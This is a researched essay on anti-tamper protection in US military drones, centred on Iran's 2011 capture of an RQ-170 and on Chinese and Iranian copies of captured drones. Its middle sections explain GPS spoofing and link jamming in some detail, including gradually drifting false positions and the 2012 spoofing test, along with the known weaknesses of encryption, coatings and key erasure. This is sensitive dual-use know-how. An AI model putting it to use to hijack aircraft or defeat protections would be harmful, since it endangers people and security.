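# Anti-tamper protection and the capture of advanced US military drones

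## What an enemy can do with a captured weapon, and how anti-tamper protection slows it

Anti-tamper protection is engineering that keeps someone who holds a weapon from studying, copying or altering it, or at least delays them. Armed forces need it because they cannot keep hold of everything they field. Aircraft crash, missiles land without exploding, and governments sell equipment to buyers whose loyalties may change. Drones make the problem worse because commanders send them over territory where they would hesitate to send a pilot, and because a downed drone has no crew to destroy its computers.

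A buyer can measure a drone's range and reliability on every flight, but can see how well it resists tampering only after an enemy captures it. Even then, the captor has good reason to hide what he found or to claim discoveries he didn't make. Buyers may well spend too little on anti-tamper protection as a result. The US military's lost drones, from the RQ-170 stealth aircraft that Iran captured in 2011 to the losses of the 2026 war with Iran, raise the question of whether it has done so. The same question now applies to AI models that run on hardware an enemy might capture.

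### Three kinds of harm

The Department of Defense directive *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015) defines anti-tamper protection as systems engineering meant to "prevent or delay exploitation" of the most valuable parts of a US weapon. Exploitation here covers everything a captor does to gain from the system. The three harms the directive names are countermeasure development, unintended technology transfer, and alteration of the system. The directive was still in force in August 2026, according to *DoW Issuances*, a list kept by the same department under its new name, the Department of War.

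A hypothetical drone, the Plover, serves as an example. It carries a camera, a radio that hops between frequencies to avoid jamming (an enemy's attempt to drown out its signal with noise), and software that identifies vehicles in the video. Its engine fails over enemy territory, and it glides into a field and lands nearly intact.

The captor's engineers might extract the radio's hopping rule from its software and build a jammer that follows the hops, a countermeasure that would work against every Plover still flying. *The Role and Nature of Anti-Tamper Techniques in U.S. Defense Acquisition* (Huber and Scott, 1999) opens with a similar fictional case. An uncrewed combat aircraft crashes after a malfunction, and its air-to-air missile lies in plain sight on the ground, apparently undamaged. The missile's advantage over enemy jamming depends on algorithms in its processor, so an enemy who downloads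 them can update his jammers and regain control of the air within days.

Unintended technology transfer means that the captor uses the captured technology in weapons he builds himself. He copies the Plover's recognition software into his own drones and skips the years of work behind it. Huber and Scott's historical example is the AIM-9, an American air-to-air missile of the 1950s. The Soviet Union acquired the missile and quickly built a near-copy, which NATO called the "Atoll".

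Alteration means changing the system so that it serves someone else. The captor could repair the Plover, replace its software and fly it against its former owners. The risk exists even without capture, because a foreign customer who bought a Plover with built-in limits might try to remove them. The directive covers export versions as well as American ones.

A captor needs different things to carry out each of these harms. To build a jammer, it needs an understanding of the weapon and some electronics. To copy the weapon, it needs factories, materials and trained people, so a rich country can gain far more than a poor one from the same wreck. To alter the weapon, it needs enough control over the software to make the machine accept new instructions.

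### Deciding what to protect

Nobody can protect every part of an aircraft, so the Department of Defense singles out what it calls critical program information. The department's *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification and Protection* (2015) defines this as the elements of a capability that give US forces a technical advantage and would undermine that advantage if compromised. These elements can be software algorithms or specific hardware, and they can be in training and maintenance equipment as well as in the weapon.

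The Department of Defense's *Technology and Program Protection Guidebook* (2022) gives a way to find them. Engineers break the system down as far as they can and look for anything that performs better than what is sold commercially or already in an adversary's inventory. On the Plover, this test excludes the motor and the shop-bought autopilot. The hopping rule meets it, and the recognition software does too, but only for as long as it performs better than what anyone can download.

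The guidebook does not count waypoints, target locations, manufacturing details, known weaknesses of the system or unmodified commercial parts as critical program information. Many of these are secret and covered by other security rules, but they do not trigger an anti-tamper requirement. A drone can therefore satisfy the anti-tamper policy and still have useful intelligence in its memory when captured, such as the Plover's route and last week's video.

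Woods (2022), in *Critical Program Information Identification*, a briefing by the Pentagon official then in charge of anti-tamper policy, set out several definitions of critical program information in use across the department, some much broader than others. Woods suggested a separate name for the narrow category that matters after a capture, the advantages contained in the weapon itself that someone could get at with the weapon on a workbench.

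How much protection an item deserves depends mainly on the consequence of compromise and the item's exposure. Consequence is the damage to US military advantage, plus the time and resources needed to regain that advantage. Exposure is the likelihood that an adversary will get hold of the weapon, which depends mainly on where it operates. An experimental radar that never leaves a guarded test range may have enormous consequence but too little exposure to make a strong case for expensive protection. The case is also weak for a cheap quadcopter that infantry lose every week, because its capture would do little damage. The case is strongest for something like a stealthy reconnaissance drone, which carries advanced technology and flies over the adversaries who most want it. The guidebook also considers the adversary's interest and skill, and the system's known vulnerabilities.

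### How the main techniques work, and what each leaves open

Only the general principles of anti-tamper protection are public. *Defense Acquisitions* (2004), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, explains that the techniques used on any particular system are usually classified because disclosure could help a captor. The Department of Defense's *Announcing the 2026 DoD Anti-Tamper Conference* shows that this secrecy continues, since people who wanted to attend had to prove a security clearance and a need to know. Outsiders therefore cannot inspect the protection on a given drone and have to judge it from captures, audits and budgets.

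*What Is Anti Tamper*, from the Department of Defense office that runs the programme, sorts anti-tamper methods into four approaches: deter, impede, detect and respond. The first two discourage or slow a captor who is already at work, while the other two sense tampering and trigger a countermeasure.

Engineers encrypt the weapon's software, so a captor who copies the memory can't read it without the key. Huber and Scott reprint code-breaking times from 1997, which rise steeply with key length: two seconds for a 40-bit key, 35 hours for 56 bits, about a year for 64 bits and 70,000 years for 80. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so eight more bits multiply the work by 256, which turns 35 hours into about a year. Computers are much faster now, but a millionfold gain in speed cancels only about 20 bits, and the same table gives 10<sup>19</sup> years for a 128-bit key. A sensible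 captor will look for a key that long rather than try to guess it. The drone has to decrypt its own software to fly, so the key, or some means of producing it, is normally on board.

Protective coatings guard the chip that holds such secrets. A thin opaque layer hides the circuitry and sticks to it so firmly that stripping off the layer wrecks the circuit. The coating protects less against someone who leaves the chip intact and monitors it in normal operation, which Semiconductor Engineering's *Scaling Anti-Tamper Protection To Meet Escalating Threats* ranks as the attack requiring the least effort. Working chips leak information through side channels, which are unintended physical traces such as power use and radio emission. A captor with twenty wrecks can also ruin several processors and still have others to study, unlike a captor with only one.

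Coatings can also harm the weapon. GAO found a programme whose coating made the system malfunction. A national laboratory's remedy melted key components, and the contractor had to develop a different coating.

Key erasure is one of the detect-and-respond approaches. A sensor detects that someone has opened the housing, and a circuit wipes the key before the intruder can reach it. The scrambled software remains, but nothing on board can unscramble it. Some components go further and damage themselves beyond repair. People used to destroy secrets by hand. Navies put weights in their code books so that the books would sink, and cipher clerks used settings printed in water-soluble ink. Anderson and Kuhn (1996), in *Tamper Resistance*, point out that such measures relied on an alert operator and surprise attacks often defeated them. Even a crew with some warning may not destroy everything. Before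 a US aircraft made an emergency landing on China's Hainan Island in 2001, its crew tried to destroy the computers and hard drives. At least some sensitive information is still thought to have reached the Chinese government, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Anti-tamper technologies seek to keep critical military systems data* (2010).

An automatic system avoids the risk that an operator will panic or run out of time, but it has other weaknesses. It generally needs power, which a wreck may not have for long. It also needs a way to distinguish tampering from maintenance. Huber and Scott warn that lifting a cover at a repair depot could set off the charge underneath. If the trigger is too sensitive, the drone may erase its data in rough air, but a less sensitive trigger may not distinguish a gentle landing in the wrong country from any other landing. Erasing a key protects only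 the data encrypted with it, so a captor can still study the wing's shape, the skin's material and the layout of the antennas.

Every technique has gaps, so engineers combine several. GAO gives the example of encrypted data on a chip that also has a protective coating. The layers help only if the captor has to get through all of them, a point Huber and Scott illustrate with a house where a special bolt on the front door does not protect the back gate.

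An enemy can sometimes learn a protected weapon's secrets by capturing another system that uses the same technology without protection. An intelligence official told GAO about two military services that used the same critical technology, which only one of them had protected. The services eventually protected both systems, but the official thought the same thing could happen again.

### Why delay is the aim

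GAO's auditors write that anti-tamper techniques "will not prevent exploitation". The techniques delay it, and whether the delay is long enough depends on how long the secret needs to last. Suppose the Plover's recognition software will be obsolete in five years, and its protection takes a captor six years to defeat. The protection has succeeded, because the software is useless by the time the captor can exploit it. If the software would stay useful for fifteen years, the same six-year delay leaves the captor with nine years of benefit.

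The need for protection can end when the secret becomes obsolete or when the owner changes what the captor learned. If engineers can replace the software containing the Plover's hopping rule across the fleet in two months, the protection has to hold for two months. Nobody can update a stealth aircraft's shape, so that secret has to last for as long as the aircraft flies. This is why the official definition of consequence includes the time and resources needed to regain an advantage. According to AcqNotes' *Anti Tamper*, a reference page on defence procurement, a programme's anti-tamper plan should state both how long the protection is meant to delay a captor and how long a redesign would take after a compromise.

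Because anti-tamper protection provides delay, a programme can compare its cost with the time it gains. Huber and Scott consider a case in which $10 million buys five years of protection for a programme that is spending $50 million on its whole development. They doubt that this is worth an extra 20 percent, but the same $10 million would look much better spent if it bought ten years for a larger programme. They also describe a custom processor that commercial chips will match within three to five years, and conclude that heavy protection for it makes little sense. Defence contractors have pressed the same point on the Pentagon. Woods's briefing records the industry's view that money spent on protecting old technology is taken from new capability.

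The reasoning is sound, but an estimate that protection will hold for six years is a guess about the skill, budget and patience of a foreign laboratory that may not exist yet, and of any foreign partners that may help it. A programme also has to make this guess early, because adding protection after the design has settled costs far more. If the programme underestimates the laboratory or its partners, it may not find out until years after the drone is lost.

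### Four defences that people confuse

Much discussion of lost drones treats four separate efforts as one.

Avoiding loss means keeping the aircraft out of enemy hands. The Plover might have a quiet engine, a navigation system that rejects spoofing (false signals, such as fake GPS, that a receiver takes for real), and a lost-link procedure that flies it home when it loses contact with its operators. To keep the enemy from recovering a downed drone, its owners might send a team to fetch it, bomb it, or plan routes so that a failing aircraft falls into deep water. Anti-tamper protection resists exploitation once the enemy has the drone. Designers can also leave sensitive parts out. The Plover could send plain video to a ground station that runs the recognition software, so that the wreck contains little of value beyond a camera and a radio. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a version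 of this for exports, in which engineers remove technologies that US law does not allow to leave the country.

Confusing loss avoidance with capture resistance distorts any judgement about investment. A radio that resists jamming helps to avoid loss, but it also helps the drone do its job on ordinary missions, so commanders have their own reasons to pay for it. A coating on a chip does nothing for a drone that returns safely. Heavy spending on keeping drones in the air is therefore weak evidence of capture resistance, which depends on how little a captor can gain once he holds the system. Only anti-tamper protection and leaving out sensitive parts limit that gain.

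Leaving things out is the more dependable of the two, since no laboratory can extract software that was never on board. But a Plover that relies on computers on the ground needs a radio link, and an enemy can jam that link, leaving the drone blind and open to attack. The more a military wants its drones to keep working without contact, the more it has to put inside them, up to and including an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that let whoever has them run the model.

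## The RQ-170 that Iran captured in 2011

In December 2011 an RQ-170 Sentinel ended up nearly whole in Iran, a hostile country, much like the imaginary Plover. The Sentinel is an unarmed reconnaissance drone that Lockheed Martin built for the US Air Force. It has one jet engine, no tail and a wingspan of about 66 feet, and it resembles a small B-2 stealth bomber. Its shape, probably helped by special coatings, reflects little of a radar's energy back to the radar. The first one flew in December 2005, according to *Lockheed Martin RQ-170 Sentinel* (Parsch, 2024). Photographers took pictures of the type at Kandahar airfield in southern Afghanistan in 2007, and the Air Force acknowledged it two years later.

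The Sentinel's targets were across Afghanistan's borders, since the Taliban had no radar and could be watched without a stealth drone. The CIA already flew Predator and Reaper drones over Pakistan's tribal areas, often with the approval of Pakistani leaders, but those drones show up on radar. Flights without approval, and flights into Iran, required a stealth drone. Air & Space's *The Drone that Stalked Bin Laden* reconstructs this role from interviews with military aviators. The Sentinel is best known for watching Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan, which US forces raided in May 2011.

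A senior official said in the Los Angeles Times' *Drone that crashed in Iran may give away U.S. secrets* that the captured aircraft was on a CIA mission, though US military personnel helped fly it. UPI (2011) reported that military officials told CNN it was looking for suspected nuclear sites.

### What is established about the loss

US officials said they lost contact with the drone on November 29, according to Government Executive's *Officials* (2011). Iran announced on December 4 that it had brought the aircraft down. The same day ISAF (2011), the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, said the Iranians might be referring to an unarmed reconnaissance aircraft that had been flying over western Afghanistan "late last week" when its operators lost control. That statement fits badly with later information, because November 29 was a Tuesday and the drone lay near Kashmar, about 140 miles inside north-eastern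 Iran.

Iranian television showed the aircraft on December 8. It had a dent in the left wing, and anti-American banners hid the underside and the landing gear. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran TV airs video of U.S. drone* (2011) reported that a senior US official confirmed that evening that it was an RQ-170. Another official, with access to intelligence, had already described the drone as largely intact.

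American officials later told reporters that the drone had broken into three main pieces, and that the Iranians had put it back together and repainted it for the cameras, according to Ynetnews. They argued, among other things, that the aircraft looked white in the video when the real one is charcoal grey, as reported in *U.S.: Drone on display in Iran crashed* (2011). Colour on a television screen is weak evidence, however, and Fulghum and Sweetman (2009), two reporters for the trade magazine Aviation Week, wrote in *NextGen UAVs* that the Kandahar photographs had shown a medium grey. The banners make it impossible to check the rest of the officials' account, but even if it was right, Iran held most of a Sentinel.

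On December 12, a reporter asked President Obama whether Iran could use what it learned from the drone to weaken American security. Obama declined to discuss classified intelligence but said, "We have asked for it back" (Public Papers of the Presidents, *The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Nuri al-Maliki of Iraq*, 2011). Secretary of State Hillary Clinton said that afternoon that she did not expect Iran to comply (ABC News, *Obama*, 2011). Iran refused to return the drone.

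### Hijacking or malfunction

The fullest account of a hijacking comes from an unnamed Iranian engineer, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, who worked for one of the teams studying the captured aircraft. He said that Iranian specialists first jammed the drone's communications, which put it on autopilot. They then sent it false GPS signals, so that the autopilot calculated that it had reached its base in Afghanistan and landed near Kashmar. By his account, this did not require breaking into the encrypted control link. He said that the drone's underside was damaged because the landing site and the base differed in elevation by a few metres. He also said that Iran had developed the technique by studying simpler American drones that it had shot down or captured earlier.

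One piece of evidence in his favour predates the capture. In September 2011 an Iranian general responsible for electronic warfare told the news agency Fars about a project to change the course of guided missiles by feeding them false positions. Iran therefore did not invent the idea in December to explain a lucky find. But the general gave no proof that the project worked. Iranian officials also gave conflicting accounts of how they captured the Sentinel, and some said that Iran had shot it down.

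American officials denied any hijacking. One called the claim "ludicrous" in Fox News' *Iran Hijacked Spy Drone With GPS Hack?*, and another told the Associated Press that the Iranians "had nothing to do with it". Officials were less clear about what had gone wrong, though some blamed the navigation system. A later CIA review, which former officials described in Fox News' *US data in Iranian hands after downed drone*, pointed to one of the three main data streams that the drone sent to its operator. That stream had begun to carry bad information. Investigators wondered whether it had led the operator to land the aircraft in Iran without knowing it, but they never reproduced the fault.

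Malfunction remained a hypothesis because the suspected fault was not reproduced. It may still have occurred, since intermittent faults are hard to repeat even with the machine on a bench, and this machine was in Iran. Government Executive wrote that officials saw no evidence of hacking, but that it was unclear how they could have known. A receiver that accepts a false signal reports a normal position, so the operators' records might look the same whether or not the signal was false. Each government also benefited from its own account, since a hijacking gave Iran prestige and a malfunction spared Washington from admitting a weakness that its other drones might share.

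### Finding the drone and cutting its link

The engineer's account can be true only if every step in it was possible. Iran would have had to find the drone, cut its radio link and feed its GPS receiver a false position without the other instruments revealing the deception. The autopilot would then have had to land the aircraft on unfamiliar ground without wrecking it.

Finding a stealth aircraft is difficult but possible. A retired aviator told Air & Space that some radars could probably detect a Sentinel without being able to track it or aim at it. Detection alone may be enough for jamming, which needs only the target's rough location, but spoofing a moving aircraft precisely requires much more. The engineer said that Iran had been watching American drones since 2007. In *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?* (2011), Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who doubted the hijacking story, wrote that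 it was still important to learn how Iran could have spotted the drone at all.

Jamming the link is the most believable part of the account. John Bumgarner, of a research institute on cyber attacks, told the Los Angeles Times it was technically possible. Kevin Gambold, of a British drone company, said he would be amazed if the Iranians knew how to bring down a Sentinel electronically. His doubt about Iranian skill is a poor basis for ruling out jamming, which takes far less skill than spoofing. Iran had also reportedly bought Russian equipment suited to jamming.

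### Deceiving the GPS receiver

A GPS receiver works out its position by timing signals from several satellites. Each satellite repeats a code, and the receiver shifts its own copy until the two match. The size of the shift shows how long the signal took to arrive. Anyone with the right transmitter can imitate the civilian code, which is public, but imitating the encrypted military code requires the key.

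Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012), in *Drone Hack*, call the Iranian claims "highly questionable" because an American spy drone should have been using the military GPS signal, which is almost impossible to forge. They also report some experts' suggestion that the drone might have been programmed to fall back on civilian GPS whenever it lost the military signal. Iran could then have jammed the military signal without needing a key and forged the civilian one, which a university laboratory could attempt. No public evidence shows that the RQ-170 had such a fallback.

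The three engineers, from the University of Texas at Austin, made that attempt in 2012 on a small civilian drone. Their spoofer received signals from the real satellites and generated counterfeits that lined up with them to within a few metres at the drone's antenna. It broadcast the counterfeits at first too weakly to have any effect. When the team raised the power slightly above that of the real signals, the receiver locked on to the counterfeits. The team could then move the drone's calculated position by gradually shifting the timing of the false signals. They counted a receiver as fully captured once each false signal was either at least ten times as powerful as the real one or 2 microseconds away from it, the time in which a radio signal travels about 600 metres.

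The main test took place on June 19, 2012, at White Sands Missile Range, at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security. The target was a Hornet Mini, a ten-pound helicopter drone of a type that police forces use. It hovered about 60 feet above the ground, and the spoofer stood on a hilltop 620 metres away. False signals made the navigation software wrongly register a climb, and the autopilot compensated by flying the drone down towards the ground. WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012), an account by the laboratory's parent research group, reports that a safety pilot took over just before the drone hit. Across the White Sands test and others on its own campus, the team briefly controlled the drone in all three dimensions.

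The Hornet Mini had a civilian receiver, so the experiment did not test the encryption that Iran faced. It was also a much easier target, because the team owned the drone, knew where it was and attacked it from half a mile away while it hovered. Shepard and colleagues stress that a spoofer's operator takes over the autopilot's job of correcting errors, which requires knowing the drone's true position to within metres in real time. Iran would have needed the same knowledge about a jet designed to evade radar. They write that it is not difficult to crash a drone with a spoofer, but it is difficult to control one finely. They did not try to fly the Hornet Mini to a distant place and land it.

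The experiment weakens the argument that Iran lacked the ability. Shepard and colleagues estimated that more than 100 university researchers worldwide could each build a sophisticated civilian spoofer from scratch in a year. A country with a military electronics industry could surely find a few such people. The dispute therefore depends mainly on how the Sentinel's navigation worked, which the US government has not disclosed. Todd Humphreys, who ran the Texas laboratory, doubted the Iranian claim because the drone probably had access to the encrypted signals. WIRED's *Iran's Alleged Drone Hack* (2011), which drew on an interview with him, described a hijacking as possible but much harder than Iran had made it sound.

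### Inertial navigation, the lost link and the landing

False GPS signals would not have been enough if the drone checked them against something else. An aviator told Air & Space that the Sentinel probably combined GPS with inertial navigation. An inertial system measures the aircraft's accelerations and turns and uses them to calculate the distance and direction travelled. It uses no outside signal, so nobody can send it a false one, but small measuring errors accumulate.

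Kashmar is a few hundred miles from Kandahar, so for the autopilot to mistake one for the other, the false GPS position had to end up that far from the true one. If the gap was 300 miles and the inertial system drifted by one mile an hour, then after a ten-hour flight the inertial position would be wrong by about ten miles but would differ from the GPS position by about 300, which software that compared the two would detect.

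An attacker might avoid such an obvious mismatch by moving the false position slowly. Aircraft commonly use GPS to correct inertial drift, so the inertial estimate could be gradually corrected to the wrong place. A 2003 Los Alamos National Laboratory report, quoted by the Christian Science Monitor, describes how a spoofer could "walk the target to a false position" in this way. The Hornet Mini also carried inertial sensors and was still spoofed, but its spoofers needed to create an error of only a few metres. To build up an error of 300 miles in three hours, Iran would have had to move the false position away from the true one at 100 miles an hour, which is a lot of drift for any software to accept as normal. The claimed method is much more plausible if the inertial system had already failed or if the software always gave GPS priority over it. Either would be an American fault that Iran exploited,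 so both governments' explanations would be partly true.

The engineer's account also requires that a Sentinel try to land after losing its link. Loren Thompson, an analyst who also consulted for Lockheed, supported this when he said in Dawn that the aircraft's lost-link procedure was to fly itself back to base. The aviation journalist David Cenciotti disagreed in The Aviationist's *Captured U.S. stealthy drone was hijacked exploiting GPS vulnerability* (2011). He wrote that the procedure did not include an automatic landing, because wind and other traffic make one too risky, and that the drone would circle until its operators restored the link or it ran out of fuel.

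If Cenciotti was right, a deceived Sentinel would have circled over Kashmar until it ran out of fuel and glided down, rather than landing there on purpose. The same could have happened without deception if the link had failed and the navigation system had malfunctioned on its own. One analyst suggested to Fox News that the drone had simply run out of fuel.

The landing damage does little to settle the matter. The engineer's explanation is possible. If the autopilot's figure for the ground height is a few metres too low, the aircraft will hit the ground too fast, and if it is too high, the aircraft will drop the last few metres. But this assumes that the drone took its height from GPS. The Hornet Mini, a far simpler machine, measured its height with an altimeter and did not use the GPS height. Cenciotti also pointed out that a landing takes more than the right altitude. The drone would have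 approached on the heading of its home runway, along a path planned to avoid obstacles near its real base, and he found it hard to believe that nothing was in its way at Kashmar.

A flying wing with a failed engine might also glide to flat ground with a dented wing and a torn belly. Before Iran showed any pictures, a military official said in ABC News' *U.S. Continues Radio Silence on Drone Held by Iran* (2011) that the aircraft might be largely intact, depending on its glide path. The drone's good condition, which many people took as proof of a hijacking, is about what that official expected from a malfunction.

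Iran may well have jammed the link. For the rest of the engineer's account to be true, the aircraft's navigation must have had at least one serious weakness, which nobody has shown. The aircraft probably also had to attempt an automatic landing, which one well-informed critic says it would not have done. A malfunction requires fewer coincidences, but the US government has published no evidence of one.

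### Why nobody destroyed it

Reports disagree on whether the Sentinel could destroy itself. Gambold assumed that an aircraft with so many classified systems would have a self-destruct mechanism. Government Executive wrote that officials had hoped it would self-destruct. Carr (2011), in *Open Source Analysis of the RQ-170 Stealth Sentinel Loss to Iran*, urged the Air Force to "reinstall" the capability, which implies that it had been removed, but the same post quotes a press report that lists automatic self-destruction among the drone's safeguards. According to the engineer, the Revolutionary Guards who recovered the drone realised that it might blow up, but were too excited to keep away.

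Thompson thought a mechanical failure was the most likely reason the drone had neither destroyed itself nor flown home. He concluded that Iran must have only small, damaged pieces from which it could learn little. The video disproved that conclusion within days, but a mechanical failure remains possible. Automatic destruction is generally hard to rely on because the fault that brings an aircraft down can also disable the system meant to destroy it.

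A malfunctioning drone is programmed to dump the intelligence it has collected, but investigators thought the bad data stream might have prevented this, according to Fox News's account of the CIA review. An official told the Associated Press (AP) that Iran would find it hard to exploit the drone's data and technology because of measures to limit the intelligence value of drones over hostile territory, but he gave no details. Outside experts told the AP that the data and communications were also protected by heavy encryption.

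General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, said his specialists had decoded the drone's memory, and he offered details of its past flights as proof. The Iran Primer's *Can Iran Replicate U.S. Drones?* reports that one of these was a flight over bin Laden's compound. This proves little, because American newspapers had already written about the Sentinel's part in the bin Laden operation. In February 2013, Iranian television broadcast video that it said came from the drone, including a landing at Kandahar, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran airs footage allegedly from captured US drone*.

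If that video is genuine, some of the data survived in a form Iran could read. But there are other ways to get American drone video. In 2009 US forces found that Iran-backed militants in Iraq had been recording unencrypted Predator broadcasts with cheap commercial software. The landing footage would be strong evidence only if someone could show it came from the Sentinel's own cameras. Old video and flight routes would not count as critical program information under the Pentagon's current guidebook, but losing them could still do harm. The official who confirmed the drone's identity said a major concern was that Iran might learn which places the United States had been watching.

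US officials had a few days to act. According to Fox News' *U.S. considered sending commandos to get drone downed in Iran*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, they knew at once that the drone had come down in eastern Iran and at first believed the Iranians hadn't noticed. They considered sending American commandos from Afghanistan, or allied agents already inside Iran, to retrieve it. They also considered sending a team to blow it up, or destroying it from the air.

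They rejected every option because Iran might discover the operation and could call a raid on its territory an act of war. An official said that nobody warmed to the idea because it "could become a larger incident". Dick Cheney, the former vice-president, later argued that Obama should have ordered an air strike at once. A strike would have protected the technology better than anything else available by then, but it would also have risked war and revealed a secret flight that Iran, as far as Washington knew, had not detected. A military is often unwilling to bomb the places where it most needs a stealth drone, so it cannot count on destroying one after a crash, and any protection must already be on board.

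### Was it designed to be lost?

One way to protect sensitive technology from capture is to leave it out of the aircraft, and some people think the RQ-170's designers did this. Two years before the capture, the reporters Fulghum and Sweetman argued from photographs that the designers had avoided highly sensitive technologies. The front edges of the wing did not look sharp, and sharp edges are normally considered essential for avoiding strong radar reflections. The landing gear doors seemed to have squared-off edges, and the wing did not shield the engine's exhaust. Their explanation was that a fleet of single-engine aircraft without pilots is certain to lose some to crashes. Critics had attacked Quartz, an earlier stealth drone that was never completed, as "pearls too precious to wear", because commanders would be too afraid of losing its secrets to use it.

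There is some historical support for this. After the emergency landing on Hainan Island in 2001, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld held an all-day meeting on how to keep watching countries such as China without losing classified equipment or crews. The leading option, according to Fulghum and Sweetman, was a new stealthy drone, so officials were thinking about capture when they began looking for such an aircraft. But the Air Force command that would fly it wanted a drone that was very hard to detect, which calls for more sensitive technology. Fulghum and Sweetman also do not show that the RQ-170 came directly from that meeting.

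The blunt edges and simple exhaust in the photographs could also have been chosen because they are cheaper and quicker to build, which would suit a rushed programme even if nobody had considered capture. No one can measure a radar reflection from a photograph, and published assessments differ. Parsch says the prototype had a very low radar signature, while Fulghum and Sweetman saw only moderate stealth.

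After the loss, several commentators thought the damage was limited, though for different reasons. In The Christian Science Monitor's *How valuable is downed US drone to Iran?*, the aviation writer Tyler Rogoway guessed that the wreck was comparable to American stealth technology of the early 1990s with a few sensitive modern systems on board, which would fit a design that leaves secrets out. John Pike, who ran the military research website GlobalSecurity.org, told the Los Angeles Times that stealth materials had already spread around the world, an argument that does not depend on how the drone was designed. An F-117 stealth aircraft had been shot down over Serbia in 1999, and US officials believed that China had learned from the pieces.

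Peter Singer, who studied military robotics at the Brookings Institution, was more worried about what the drone carried. Brookings' *What Does the Downed U.S. Drone in Iran Mean for U.S. Security?* treats the general shape of a stealth aircraft as common knowledge and describes the coatings, the electronics and above all the sensors as the more serious loss. Sentinels had sometimes carried an advanced type of radar, also used by the F-22 and F-35 fighters, that can operate without revealing the aircraft's presence. If the captured drone had one on board, its loss could have helped an enemy against those fighters too.

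Two officials also thought the loss was serious. *Iran's Captured Stealth Drone* (Majumdar, 2011) reports that General Norton Schwartz, then head of the Air Force, said there was clearly "the potential for reverse engineering". His remark deserves some weight because he had good reason to play down the loss. An anonymous official told the Los Angeles Times that Iran would "have everything", and that China or Russia would have it too.

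The case that the RQ-170 was designed with its possible loss in mind is therefore reasonable for the airframe but weak for the equipment inside. Fulghum and Sweetman made their argument before anyone needed an excuse for the loss, which counts in its favour, but all their evidence concerns the outside of the aircraft. The planners of the last flight chose its sensors to search for nuclear sites, and a cheap, slightly dated airframe does not protect any up-to-date radar it carries.

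### What remains unknown

The US government has never published a finding on why the drone came down. It also has not disclosed whether the aircraft could fall back on civilian GPS, which is the fact that would help most in judging how credible the engineer's story is.

Outsiders know even less about the anti-tamper protection. The drone may have carried some, which may have worked, failed or never triggered. Iran later displayed drones modelled on the Sentinel, but it could have copied the outer shape from the captured aircraft without defeating any protection on the electronics. The banners around the drone when Iran displayed it in December 2011 probably hid the most valuable evidence. Without knowing which sensors were behind them and whether those sensors survived the landing, nobody outside the two governments can judge the value of what Iran captured.

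## What Iran and China built from captured American drones

Iran held most of a Sentinel drone from December 2011. The harm to the United States depends on what Iran could do with it, and the best public evidence of that is the drones Iran built afterwards. The outcome is clearer in China's case. China recovered American reconnaissance drones in the 1960s and had its own version in service by 1980.

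Copies are evidence only of technology transfer. A captor who has found a countermeasure will probably keep it secret, so the copies show the minimum the captor gained.

### What counts as a copy

A drone's outer shape is the easiest part to copy, and copying it doesn't require capturing one. *How Iran's American-style drones compare to US models* (Tollast, 2025) describes Iran's Shahed 149 as almost identical to the American Reaper. Photographs of the Reaper are easy to find, so the likeness alone doesn't prove that Iranian engineers ever took one apart.

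The mechanical parts, including the engine, the control surfaces and the launch and landing equipment, are harder to copy. A copy that flies must have working versions of these parts, but its builders may have bought or designed them rather than copied them.

Photographs reveal little about a drone's electronics and software, which include the sensors, radios and autopilot, and the code that runs them. Evidence about these has to come from someone who has opened up the copy, or from performance that would be impossible without them.

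The hardest level is materials and manufacturing, which covers the alloys, composites and coatings and the methods for producing them reliably. The best evidence that a captor has reached this level is a series of aircraft that perform as well as the original.

### China's version of the Firebee

In the 1960s the United States sent Firebees, jet drones with cameras, over China and North Vietnam. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Military UAV Industry* (2013) records that Chinese forces recovered one in North Vietnam and reverse engineered it as the WZ-5. The most detailed account, *Peking WZ-5*, is a weaker source, an article on a website for military history enthusiasts. It reports that China shot down several Firebees between 1964 and 1968 and that at least one came down relatively undamaged. It also notes a problem with those dates, because the Firebee model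 it names reportedly flew over Vietnam only from 1967 to 1971.

Engineers at the Beijing Institute of Aeronautics first rebuilt and flew an American drone, using sound parts from other wrecks and making some of the remaining parts themselves. They began work on their own version, the WZ-5, in 1969, and the first prototype flew on November 28, 1972. Chinese forces used pre-production aircraft in the 1979 border war with Vietnam, and the WZ-5 entered service in 1980. China therefore took at least four years to get from a wreck to the prototype's first flight, and about six more to use the aircraft in combat.

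There is strong evidence that China copied the Firebee's shape for its WZ-5 drone. Military Periscope's *WZ-5 UAV* describes the airframe as very similar to the Firebee's, with the same cylindrical body pointed at both ends. The mechanical layout also followed the original, but the WZ-5 used a Chinese-made turbojet, the WP-11. China launched it in mid-air from a Tu-4, a Soviet copy of the American B-29 bomber.

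The electronics were simple enough to replace. An autopilot held a preset height, speed and course for a preset time, and nobody could change the route in flight. The cameras recorded on film, so commanders could not see the images until the drone had landed by parachute. Public accounts do not establish whether the Chinese engineers copied the American circuits or built their own to do the same job.

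China put the drone into service, so it must have been able to build the engine and airframe repeatedly, though its versions may not have been as durable or reliable as the American ones. China also had some practice at copying drones by then. The Soviet Union had supplied it with La-17 target drones until 1960, and according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Chinese engineers reverse engineered those too.

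By 1980 the Firebee was an old design, so the United States lost little when China copied it, but China gained much more. *Peking WZ-5* describes the copy as the only jet of its kind that the Chinese air force had used in operations. A captor can gain much more than the owner loses, because the captor starts with less advanced technology. The American definition of critical program information covers only the owner's loss.

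### Iran's ScanEagle

On December 4, 2012, exactly a year after Iran announced the capture of the Sentinel, a Revolutionary Guards admiral, Ali Fadavi, announced the capture of a ScanEagle, a small propeller drone made by a Boeing subsidiary. It has a ten-foot wingspan, cruises at about 60 knots and can stay up for more than 20 hours, according to *Iran has unveiled a new drone* (Cenciotti, 2013). Ships launch it from a catapult and recover it with a hanging rope, which a hook on its wingtip catches in flight.

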